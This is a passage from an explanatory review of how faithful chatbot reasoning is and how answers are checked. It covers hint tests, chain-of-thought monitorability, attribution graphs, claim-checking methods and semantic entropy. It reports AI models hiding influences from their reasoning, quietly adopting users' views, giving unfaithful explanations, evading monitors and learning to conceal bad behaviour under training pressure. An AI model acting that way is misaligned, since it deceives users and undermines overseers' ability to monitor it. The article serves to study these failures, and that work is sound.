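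Young's higher average doesn't establish that models have become more open. He got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure for the same model, and thinks his more explicit hints are part of the reason. The result also depends on how the chains of thought are judged. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. A second method, which searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by this method, with 98.9%, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, with 68.3%.

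The Redwood post reports the same problem. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 seemed far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had found, but with the older Claude 3 Opus, the result was close to theirs. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same hints and the same judge.

### Newer models and less obvious hints

Anthropic wrote in its model documentation that hint tests no longer worked because recent Claude models hardly used the hints. The Redwood post disputes this, based on tests of thirty models, ten of them Claude models. All of them still followed some hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones, especially when the hint was wrong.

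All thirty models were also more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a correct one, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Part of this difference arises because the researchers gave correct hints only on questions the model had first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second attempt without any help. After they removed the questions where this happened, the median difference fell to 19 points. A correct hint may also help a model find a sound argument, which makes the hint unnecessary.

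This pattern is mildly reassuring, because an unacknowledged hint harms readers most when it is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are a worrying exception. They followed wrong hints more often than most models and rarely acknowledged it. But for all the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, the judge could read only summaries of the reasoning, so an outside tester can't tell whether a missing acknowledgement was never written or was left out of the summary. In addition, an automated research system ran the experiments, and the post's author estimates about an 85% chance that all the post's basic conclusions are accurate.

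Chatbots can pick up hints that nobody typed into the question, for instance from a user's emails or stored notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each test included information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in material that a tool had fetched. The information was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers then calculated how often a model adopted the user's view without recording the decision to do so:

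unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the user's view × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of a system's answers follow the user's view, and its reasoning mentions this in 40% of those answers, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the user's view without the reasoning mentioning it.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when a text came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's view. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap between tool and message by at most 7 points.

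Each question had two sides, and across all models only 43% to 58% of the answers took the user's side, so some may have matched the user's view by coincidence. The comparison between a tool and a message is still troubling because search results reach a chatbot through tools, so the chain of thought may be least complete for the material a reader would most like to trace.

Even when the chain of thought mentions a hint, the answer often doesn't. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets this as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A user who sees only the answer will often not learn about the hint.

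### Cutting and altering the reasoning

The hint test detects influences that a model's stated reasoning leaves out. Researchers can also test whether the stated reasoning affects the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting chains of thought short, rewording them and inserting mistakes.

Take the film trilogy again, with running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The model writes "178 + 179 = 357, and 357 + 201 = 558" and then answers 558. A researcher can make three changes and have the model continue from the altered text:

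- **Cut it short.** The researcher deletes everything after 357 and asks for the answer at once. If it is still 558, the model didn't need to write the second step.
- **Insert a mistake.** The researcher changes 357 to 367 and removes the rest. If the model now answers 568, it relied on the written number. If it answers 558, it may have ignored the number, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.
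- **Reword it.** The researcher expresses the same steps in other words. If the answer changes, the original wording carried something beyond its ordinary meaning.

Young summarises their results as showing that the chain of thought's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks. A model can therefore reason faithfully about one question but write reasoning for another that does not affect its answer.

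A model's later explanation may omit reasoning that influenced its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports experiments with extreme hints, including expressions of hatred towards humans. Models could act on such reasoning and then give an acceptable-looking explanation. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer is therefore a poor substitute for reading its chain of thought.

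Outsiders can alter the reasoning of open models, but usually not that of commercial ones. Anthropic, for example, gives developers an encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning to send back with the next message. If the reasoning text was hidden and a developer writes something in its place, the system ignores the new text and restores the original.

### Tasks that a model can't do in its head

The hint test may make chains of thought look less useful than they are. Korbak and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reasoning text is most informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it writes the next token. If the task needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a person reading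 the text can follow at least part of the work.

Following a professor's recommendation to switch to option C takes hardly any steps, so a model can do it without writing about it. A low score on the hint test is therefore compatible with Korbak and colleagues' argument. An auditor may still find a long and complicated plan in the chain of thought, even if the model often fails to mention a simple hint.

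How much protection this offers depends on what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) measures this with chains of look-ups, in which each item leads to the next. The best models could reliably follow a chain of five or six steps with no written reasoning. Repeating the question in the input raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by more than 20 points on one test but lowered it on another. Extra text that contains no reasoning can evidently still give a model room for more computation. Many everyday questions need fewer than six steps, so models may not need the displayed reasoning to answer them.

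A model can also omit some influences on its answer from its written reasoning, even when the task is hard. A chatbot comparing ten pension plans may have to write out its arithmetic, but it could favour one plan because of a remark in the user's emails and not mention this.

New designs may weaken the argument further. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). A looped model runs its calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing a token. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned without leaving readable text, though they were not necessarily worried about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI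 to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable enough to monitor.

### Astra and the training of reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads its reasoning is less able to detect what the model is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

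OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and its tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence for evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI asked for it. The company still concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. It has published many of its monitorability tests and added results for earlier models, which allows comparisons over time. The findings may not hold for the current model, because OpenAI's developer documentation already uses a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in an example.

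Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's work. If the grader also checks the chain of thought and lowers the score for suspicious passages, the model can improve its score by behaving well, or by leaving those passages out while still behaving badly. OpenAI says its earlier experiments showed that models can learn to hide bad behavior in this way, and its policy is not to grade chains of thought directly.

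OpenAI later found that it had accidentally broken this rule in some training runs, including those for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

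A model's stated reasoning can be incomplete even when graders don't see it. Chen and colleagues found that after a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged the hints in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time.

A company that shows users a model's full chain of thought has a reason to train that reasoning to be polite and presentable, which could teach the model to leave things out. Showing a separate summary instead avoids that pressure, but the user then has to trust the summary.

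### Comparing an explanation with the computation

Interpretability research examines a model's internal calculations instead of the text it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", which are internal patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contributed to others and to the answer.

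The graph for this sum has two main routes. One estimates the total, somewhere in the low nineties. The other computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The sum is right and the school method is a correct way to get it, so checking the answer or the explanation's logic would have found nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the internal calculation shows that the explanation is unfaithful. Claude probably learned to add and to describe addition from different kinds of training text, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

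An attribution graph describes a simplified copy of the model that doesn't behave exactly like the original. Researchers therefore check important parts of the graph by suppressing the corresponding features in the real model and watching the output. Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In principle, a provider could use such a graph to tell a user whether a figure came mainly from a passage in the input or mainly from associations learned in training. For the 27% in the summary of Illingworth's article, that would help the user tell whether the model misread the article or invented the finding. The provider still couldn't fully explain how the model reached a long answer, and the user couldn't verify the graph without access to the model's parameters.

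### The Visible Reasoning proposal

In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services propose showing users a short rationale and a list of the sources behind an answer, ranked by influence, instead of the chain of thought. They compare this to a financial audit, in which the auditor examines the receipts instead of asking the company whether its accounts are honest.

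Their program works from the log of a system that calls tools, such as a flight search or a database of share prices. It converts each tool's result, each intermediate text the model wrote and the final answer into vectors, and measures how similar they are in meaning. Each source then gets a score:

score = 0.40 × A + 0.30 × B + 0.20 × C + 0.10 × D

- **A** is the similarity between the source and the final answer.
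- **B** is the average similarity between the source and the intermediate texts linked to it in the log.
- **C** is the share of those texts whose similarity to the source is above 0.30.
- **D** is 1 ÷ (1 + the number of those texts), so it is highest for a source with none.

If a source has no linked texts, B and C are zero, and the program changes the weights of A and D to 0.80 and 0.20. In one demonstration, a system gave career advice to an invented student using five sources. The student's social media profile had a similarity of 0.68 to the answer and no linked texts, so its score was 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.74. The panel labelled its influence "High", the label for scores of 0.70 or more.

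For sources like this one, D is always 1, so their order depends only on their similarity to the answer. As with ordinary citations, a page that agrees with what the model learned in training can therefore score highly without having influenced the answer. A source can also influence the answer without resembling it. For example, a database entry showing that a flight is full could change an entire itinerary, even if the itinerary never mentions that flight.

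Anbalagan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores "are not causal attribution". They nevertheless claim that the ranking tracks how much the answer depends on each source, and they tested this by removing sources. On a scale where 1 means that the new answer has the same meaning as the original, they found:

| Scenario | Similarity after removing the top source | Similarity after removing the bottom source |
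|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Removing the top-ranked source changed the answer more than removing the bottom-ranked one in all three scenarios. In the career scenario, doing so also changed the recommendation from policy analyst to data scientist. This is better evidence than most citation displays offer, but it is limited. The scenarios used made-up data and one old model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the test didn't check the order of the sources in between. It also used similarity of meaning both to rank the sources and to measure the change. If an answer repeats much of a source, removing that source will change the text a lot even when the recommendation stays the same.

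The textual similarity scores in the investment scenario ranged only from 0.70 for the company's accounts to 0.66 for financial news. That difference is too small to support Anbalagan and colleagues' conclusion that the system relied more on the accounts and the wider economy than on news hype.

They also showed the panel to 50 people, half students and half professionals who work on AI. Of these, 46 gave a thumbs up when asked whether it helped them understand and trust the recommendation. The study had no comparison group without the panel, and its single question combined understanding with trust. The result shows that people liked the panel, but it doesn't show that the panel helped them judge the recommendations better.

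The ranking measures resemblance, which sometimes coincides with influence, so it is not a faithful account of how the system reached its answer. The panel's other main feature, which lets users exclude a source and run the system again, comes closer. It makes the removal test available to people who can't normally perform it. One run is weak evidence, but a provider could repeat the test several times and show how often the recommendation changed.

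## Checking claims against evidence

A system can give a faithful account of how it reached an answer and still be wrong. To check the answer, a person or a program can split it into claims, look for evidence on each one and judge whether the evidence supports it. Unlike citation audits, which cover only the pages an answer cites, claim checking usually involves a separate search for evidence, so it also works on answers without sources.

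### One answer from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether children can visit the Harbour Museum (an invented example) for free. The chatbot answers: "Children enter free on weekdays, and adults pay €8. The museum occupies a former customs house. It opened in 1974 and is the most charming museum in town. Dogs are allowed."

Checking this answer takes six steps, and a mistake at any of them can change a verdict:

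| Step | Correct result | Possible mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into claims | "Children enter free on weekdays" | "Children enter free" | The museum charges children on Saturdays, so a true claim looks false |
| Restore context | "The Harbour Museum opened in 1974" | "The customs house opened in 1974" | The building dates from 1881, so a true claim looks false |
| Select what can be checked | Leave out "the most charming museum in town" | Keep it | No evidence can settle it, so it counts as unsupported |
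| Find evidence | This year's price list, with €8 for adults | The 2023 list, with €6 | A true claim looks false |
| Judge support | "Assistance dogs are welcome" does not support "Dogs are allowed" | Accept it as support | A false claim passes |
| Combine the verdicts | Report that four of five claims have support, and which one fails | Call the whole answer wrong | The user rejects a correct answer about children |

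If every step works, the checker finds six claims, excludes the opinion about charm, and finds support for four of the remaining five, a score of 80%. Several of the mistakes make a true claim look false, so the checker's errors can cause a low score.

Restoring context takes more than replacing "it" with a name. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A program might extract "John Smith supports government regulations", which reads like a complete claim. If a search finds Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, the checker will call the claim false, although the original sentence was right.

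Missing context can also lead a program to reach the right verdict using the wrong evidence. In another of their examples, the original sentence calls Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of an immigration policy. A program shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect" and confirms it with a page about a different Miller, who designs buildings.

### What each method changed

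Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a simple score for one answer:

FActScore = (1 ÷ n) × Σ s(claim)

Here n is the number of claims, and s is 1 if a chosen source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers, so refusals don't lower it. The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues therefore tested it on biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia.

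In 2023, human checkers scored ChatGPT at 58% and Perplexity, which could search the web, at 72%. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still check claims instead of sentences because one sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did, so a single verdict on any of them would have been misleading.

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in 2024. SAFE checks claims with Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites claims with vague references and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. The original version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the checker, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

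Searching the whole web lets SAFE cover more subjects but also brings in less reliable pages. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia instead. The two versions' counts of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. These correlations do not show that the two versions reached the same verdict on each claim.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted many claims that don't need checking, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the description is right, the answer gets four points for a single statement.

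VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning single events or states with the time and place details needed to identify them. It uses the neighbouring sentences to determine what words like "it" refer to. Each claim then becomes a search query, and the method checks the claim against the titles and short extracts of up to ten results. A claim passes only if the results support every part of it and none contradicts it.

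VeriScore takes over a measure from SAFE, called F1@K, that also penalises answers for saying too little:

precision P = supported claims ÷ checkable claims

recall R = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

K is the median number of claims that different models make when answering that kind of question. The museum answer has a precision of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If K is 10, its recall is 0.4 and its F1@K is 0.53. If K is 4, its recall is 1 and its F1@K is 0.89. The score depends partly on how many claims other models make. Researchers still use VeriScore with newer models as checkers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, ran it with GPT-5.

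Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft designed Claimify to deal with ambiguity. It first removes anything that can't be verified. It then looks for sentences with more than one possible meaning, such as "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which may or may not mean that each company did both. If the context doesn't show which meaning is intended, Claimify discards the sentence. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and puts any context it inferred in square brackets, so a reader can see what the program added.

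They compared the methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot:

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable information covered | Uncheckable information left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 97% | 87% | 26% |
| VeriScore | 99% | 56% | 97% |
| Claimify | 99% | 88% | 89% |

VeriScore is so selective that it misses 44% of the checkable information, along with any errors in it. SAFE covers as much as Claimify but keeps most of the opinions and other uncheckable material, which can make an accurate answer look unsupported. The comparison appears to have left out SAFE's relevance filter, which might have removed some of that material.

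Context remained a problem for all the methods. Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. The verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and search engine, and Claimify was only slightly better than the others. Some of these differences may have arisen because the two searches found different pages.

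### Judging whether the evidence supports a claim

*MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example of how hard it can be to judge whether a source supports a claim. A model wrote in its summary of a news interview that some airlines argue weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepted the excuse about the weather and rejected only the one about labour. The summary is therefore wrong about the weather, although every topic it mentions occurs in the interview. A checker has to combine several sentences to notice the error.

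MiniCheck is a small model trained to check claims whose support may be spread across several sentences. For its training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences together establish a fact, then versions that lacked one of the two. From these pairs, MiniCheck learned to label a claim as supported only if the document contained everything needed. With 770 million parameters, it was about as accurate as GPT-4 at the time and cost 400 times less to run. Cost matters because even a short biography contains 26 to 41 claims, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements.

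MiniCheck reached this accuracy on whole sentences, without splitting them into claims. Splitting can drop qualifiers such as "on weekdays". Checking whole sentences avoids this, but when a sentence fails, the reader can't tell which part is wrong.

### How accurate checkers are now

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is one of the most recent tests. It used 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven older models answered the questions, and their answers contained 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The labels apply as of a stated date because the answers to 46% of the questions can change.

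The researchers then had six models label the claims that could be true or false. The table gives the results for the two commercial models when they received the claim and its date. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. A perfect checker would score 1, and random guessing scores 0.31.

| Evidence supplied | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.59 |
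| The passage that settles the claim | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| A long extract from the same page | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Evidence helps, but both models make many mistakes even when given the decisive passage. With the long extract, about three quarters of their labels were right. Some of their mistakes are less serious, since labeling a claim "refuted" instead of "not enough evidence" still warns the reader.

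All six models did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on additional details. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the details. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 71% and 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. Since details are far more common, overall accuracy mostly reflects performance on them, although readers care more about the direct answers.

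Tests like this also depend on the human labels. *Verify with Caution* (2025), an analysis of automatic checkers, assumed that its test data was labeled with high accuracy but acknowledged that it might not be. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 earlier test sets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" and "United" both mean Manchester United to see that the document supported the statement.

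After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, the ranking changed:

| Checker | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |

A developer who trusted the original labels would have chosen MiniCheck over o1, although o1 was better on the clear examples. However, the correction may itself favour large models. To save work, Seo and colleagues re-examined an example only if at least one of four large models disagreed with its label and three model judges approved of the reasoning behind the disagreement. Wrong labels that all four models agreed with therefore stayed in the data. The researchers made the final decisions and excluded those four models from the ranking, but other large models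 may make similar mistakes.

### From error rates to conclusions

A small error rate per claim can leave most answers with at least one error. If an answer has 20 claims, each 95% likely to be right and independent of the others, the probability that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Errors within an answer probably aren't independent. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of biographies and suggest that earlier mistakes partly explain this. If three quarters of answers contain no errors and 20% of the claims in the remaining quarter are wrong, the average accuracy per claim is 95%, but only 75% of answers are entirely correct. The average per claim therefore doesn't show how many answers are free of errors.

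The checker's own mistakes complicate matters further. Suppose it catches 85% of wrong claims, mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones, and flags 20% of all the claims it examines. If e is the true error rate, then:

0.85 × e + 0.10 × (1 − e) = 0.20

e = (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) = 13.3%

For 1,000 claims, the numbers come out as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 113 | 20 | 133 |
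| Correct | 87 | 780 | 867 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

An auditor who reported the 20% would overstate the error rate by half. The correction is easy, but it requires reliable estimates of the checker's error rates, which the auditor can get only by comparing its verdicts with human ones. If humans label 100 claims as correct and the checker flags 10 of them, its true rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 16%. The corrected error rate would then lie between about 6% and 20%, even if the 85% were exactly right. With 1,000 such claims and the same share flagged, that range narrows to between 11% and 15%.

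Labelling that many claims is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 judgements by hand, which is too few for a precise correction.

The labelled claims also have to resemble the claims being audited, because a checker may do worse on some types of claim than others, such as worse on direct answers than on details. Min and colleagues found that the best automatic checker depended on which model had written the text.

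Of the 200 flagged claims, only 113 are wrong, so a flag is right 57% of the time. That gives a user good reason to look up a flagged claim before rejecting it. The absence of a flag is more informative, because 97.5% of the unflagged claims are correct.

These percentages depend on how accurate the answers are. If only 2% of claims were wrong, the same checker would flag 17 wrong claims and 98 correct ones in every 1,000, so only 15% of its flags would be right. As chatbots become more accurate, a larger share of flags will be false alarms unless the checkers improve too. Longer answers are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the checker's mistakes are independent, only 12% of entirely correct answers with 20 claims would get through without a flag.

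An auditor measuring a system's overall accuracy may need a different checker from a user verifying a single claim. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged single claims better than a method based on a small Llama model. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which inflated its overall estimates. It rated 65% of the claims in its own biographies as supported, while human checkers found 58%. The Llama method's mistakes largely cancelled out, and its estimate was 59%. The paper claims an error rate below 2% for its automatic score, but this applies to overall estimates and doesn't mean that 98% of the individual verdicts are right.

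### When the evidence is wrong

Even a perfect check of whether a source supports a claim will accept a false claim if the source is wrong. One of Perplexity's errors in the 2023 study came from Wikipedia, which said that Sajid Nadiadwala had won several awards for a first-time director for the film *Kick*. A table in Wikipedia listed only one such award, and the news article cited for the statement didn't support it.

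Someone who wants a chatbot or its checker to accept a false claim can publish a page that states it. How much damage the page does depends on how the checker combines evidence. MiniCheck counts a claim as supported if any one document supports it, so a single planted page is enough to get a false claim accepted. VeriScore requires that no search result contradict the claim, which gives some protection against planted support but means a planted contradiction can make a true claim fail. Real disagreement between search results was rare in VeriScore's tests (7 of 320 claims), so a checker could reasonably pass such cases to a person.

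Counting sources doesn't help if they copied each other. Suppose any one writer has a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong. If three writers researched it independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the first, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single source. A program given only three matching pages can't distinguish these cases. It would have to compare wording and dates, or follow the links back to where the information first appeared.

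Niwa and colleagues restricted the evidence to an approved list of 1,397 web domains, including government bodies, universities, newspapers, companies and sites that Wikipedia repeatedly cites. Such a list excludes most anonymous pages, and anyone who wants to plant a false page has to get it onto an approved site. However, the checker also ignores accurate pages on other sites. The list also treats every page on a domain as equally reliable, although a company's claims about its own product deserve more scepticism than the address it lists.

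They also excluded two fact-checking sites, because an article there might reveal the verdict and make the test too easy. There is no reason to exclude these sites when checking claims outside a test.

Some questions have no settled answer. Song and colleagues quote a model's statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. A search could easily find a historian who agrees, and perhaps another who doesn't. Min and colleagues say that FActScore doesn't suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict. A checker can still verify who holds which view, for instance whether a named historian made this argument about Johnson's impeachment. But if the checker discards disputed statements as unverifiable, an answer can present one side as fact and still get a perfect score.

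### True claims that mislead

An answer can mislead even if all its claims are true. Suppose the Harbour Museum is closed for repairs all summer. The answer "Children enter free on weekdays" may still state its prices accurately, but a family that relies on it in July will find the museum closed. No step in the process would detect the omission, because the checker examines only what the answer contains.

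Min and colleagues give a real example, a biography of Mary I of England with high factual precision. Its opening sentence says that she was queen, and it goes on to tell how she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate, but it leaves out how she regained her place and became queen.

F1@K penalises short answers but doesn't detect this kind of omission, because recall depends only on the number of supported claims. Adding true statements about the café and the gift shop could raise the museum answer's score. To find omissions, a checker would have to start from the evidence, list what a person asking this question needs to know, and see whether the answer includes it, and somebody has to decide what belongs on that list. The importance labels that Niwa and colleagues collected are a step towards such a list, but they apply only to claims already in the answer.

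### Models that check other models

Most checkers are language models themselves, so they may share the mistakes of the model they check. If both learned the same false fact in training, the checker will confirm it.

The objection is strongest when the checker relies on its own knowledge. Without evidence, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored below 0.6 in the test by Niwa and colleagues. With a relevant passage, they scored above 0.75 because they could compare the claim with a text that neither they nor the answering model had written. Two models can still misread a passage in the same way, so evidence doesn't remove every shared weakness.

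Figures reported by Seo and colleagues suggest that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet share roughly half their mistakes on clear examples, although different companies developed them. Each model scored about 86 on these examples, and they gave the same verdict 85.3% of the time. If we treat the scores as percentages of correct verdicts, both models were wrong on about 7% of the examples, which is half of the 14% that each got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would have agreed on only about 75% of the examples and both been wrong on about 2%. Some of the shared mistakes may be wrong labels that the researchers missed, which would look the same in the data.

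Using several checkers helps less when they miss the same wrong claims. If two checkers each miss 15% of wrong claims, both will miss only about 2% if their errors are independent, but the full 15% if they miss the same ones. A system that flags a claim whenever either checker objects can also produce more false alarms. If each checker independently flags 10% of correct claims, the system will flag 19% of them.

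Model judges also have biases unrelated to knowledge. Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-FACETS*, summarise earlier research on models that compare or grade whole answers. These judges tend to favour the answer they read first (by 5 to 15 percentage points in one study), longer answers, and answers from their own model family. Lucas and colleagues recommend having several models judge the same answer and reporting how far their verdicts vary.

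Only some of these biases apply to claim checking. A checker that reads one claim and one page isn't comparing two answers, and splitting an answer into short claims removes most of the advantage of length. A checker could still be too lenient toward text from its own model family. Developers can reduce this risk by using a checker from another company and hiding which model wrote the claim.

Hiding the rest of the answer from the checker can also help. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and full answer to the checker's input, the four smaller open models accepted almost every claim. One of them, LLM-jp-4, called 54% of claims supported when it saw only the claim, its date and the decisive passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and answer. It had been instructed to use the answer only to work out what words referred to. The verdicts of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5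 changed much less. A separate program can add back the context a claim needs before the check, so the checker doesn't have to see the answer.

A specialised checker isn't necessarily more independent. MiniCheck was trained partly on examples that GPT-4 wrote and labelled, so it may have inherited some of GPT-4's mistakes. Human labels are the usual remedy, but people sometimes disagree. For VeriScore, three annotators judged 50 claims against the same search results, and all three agreed on 82% of the claims. An auditor who uses human labels to measure a checker's errors therefore needs more than one person per claim and a way to mark claims as ambiguous.

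## Checking by repeated sampling and internal signals

A checker that compares claims with evidence depends on a search that may find nothing useful. Other methods look for warning signs in the model itself: how much its answers vary from run to run, how much confidence it states, and what happens in its internal calculations as it writes. They can show that an answer is unreliable, but not what the right answer is.

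### Why token probability is a poor guide

The probability that a model gives each token should help identify wrong answers, as Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain in *SelfCheckGPT*. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability because its training data mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", many words are about equally likely, and the one the model selects may well be wrong.

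However, the probabilities also depend on wording. Suppose a user asks when the Harbour Museum, the invented museum from the earlier example, opened, and the model has four possible answers:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "1974" | 0.4 |
| "It opened in 1974" | 0.3 |
| "The museum has been open since 1974" | 0.2 |
| "1881" | 0.1 |

No single answer reaches 50%, although the model gives the year 1974 nine times out of ten. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes:

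entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and its unit is the nat when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is 1.28 nats over the four answers above but only 0.33 over the two years, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed computing entropy over meanings instead of wordings. Their method has four steps:

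1. **Sample.** Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. **Group.** Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to "What is the capital of France?". A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges entailment.
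3. **Add up.** Add the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. **Compute.** Semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group).

Some providers don't reveal probabilities. A "discrete" version of the method therefore uses each group's share of the samples as P(group), and it performed about as well. If seven of ten answers say that the museum opened in 1974, two say 1881 and one says 1978, the result is:

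−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Semantic entropy across ten samples is highest when all ten differ in meaning, at ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. A developer can set a threshold above which the system warns the user, runs a search or declines to answer.

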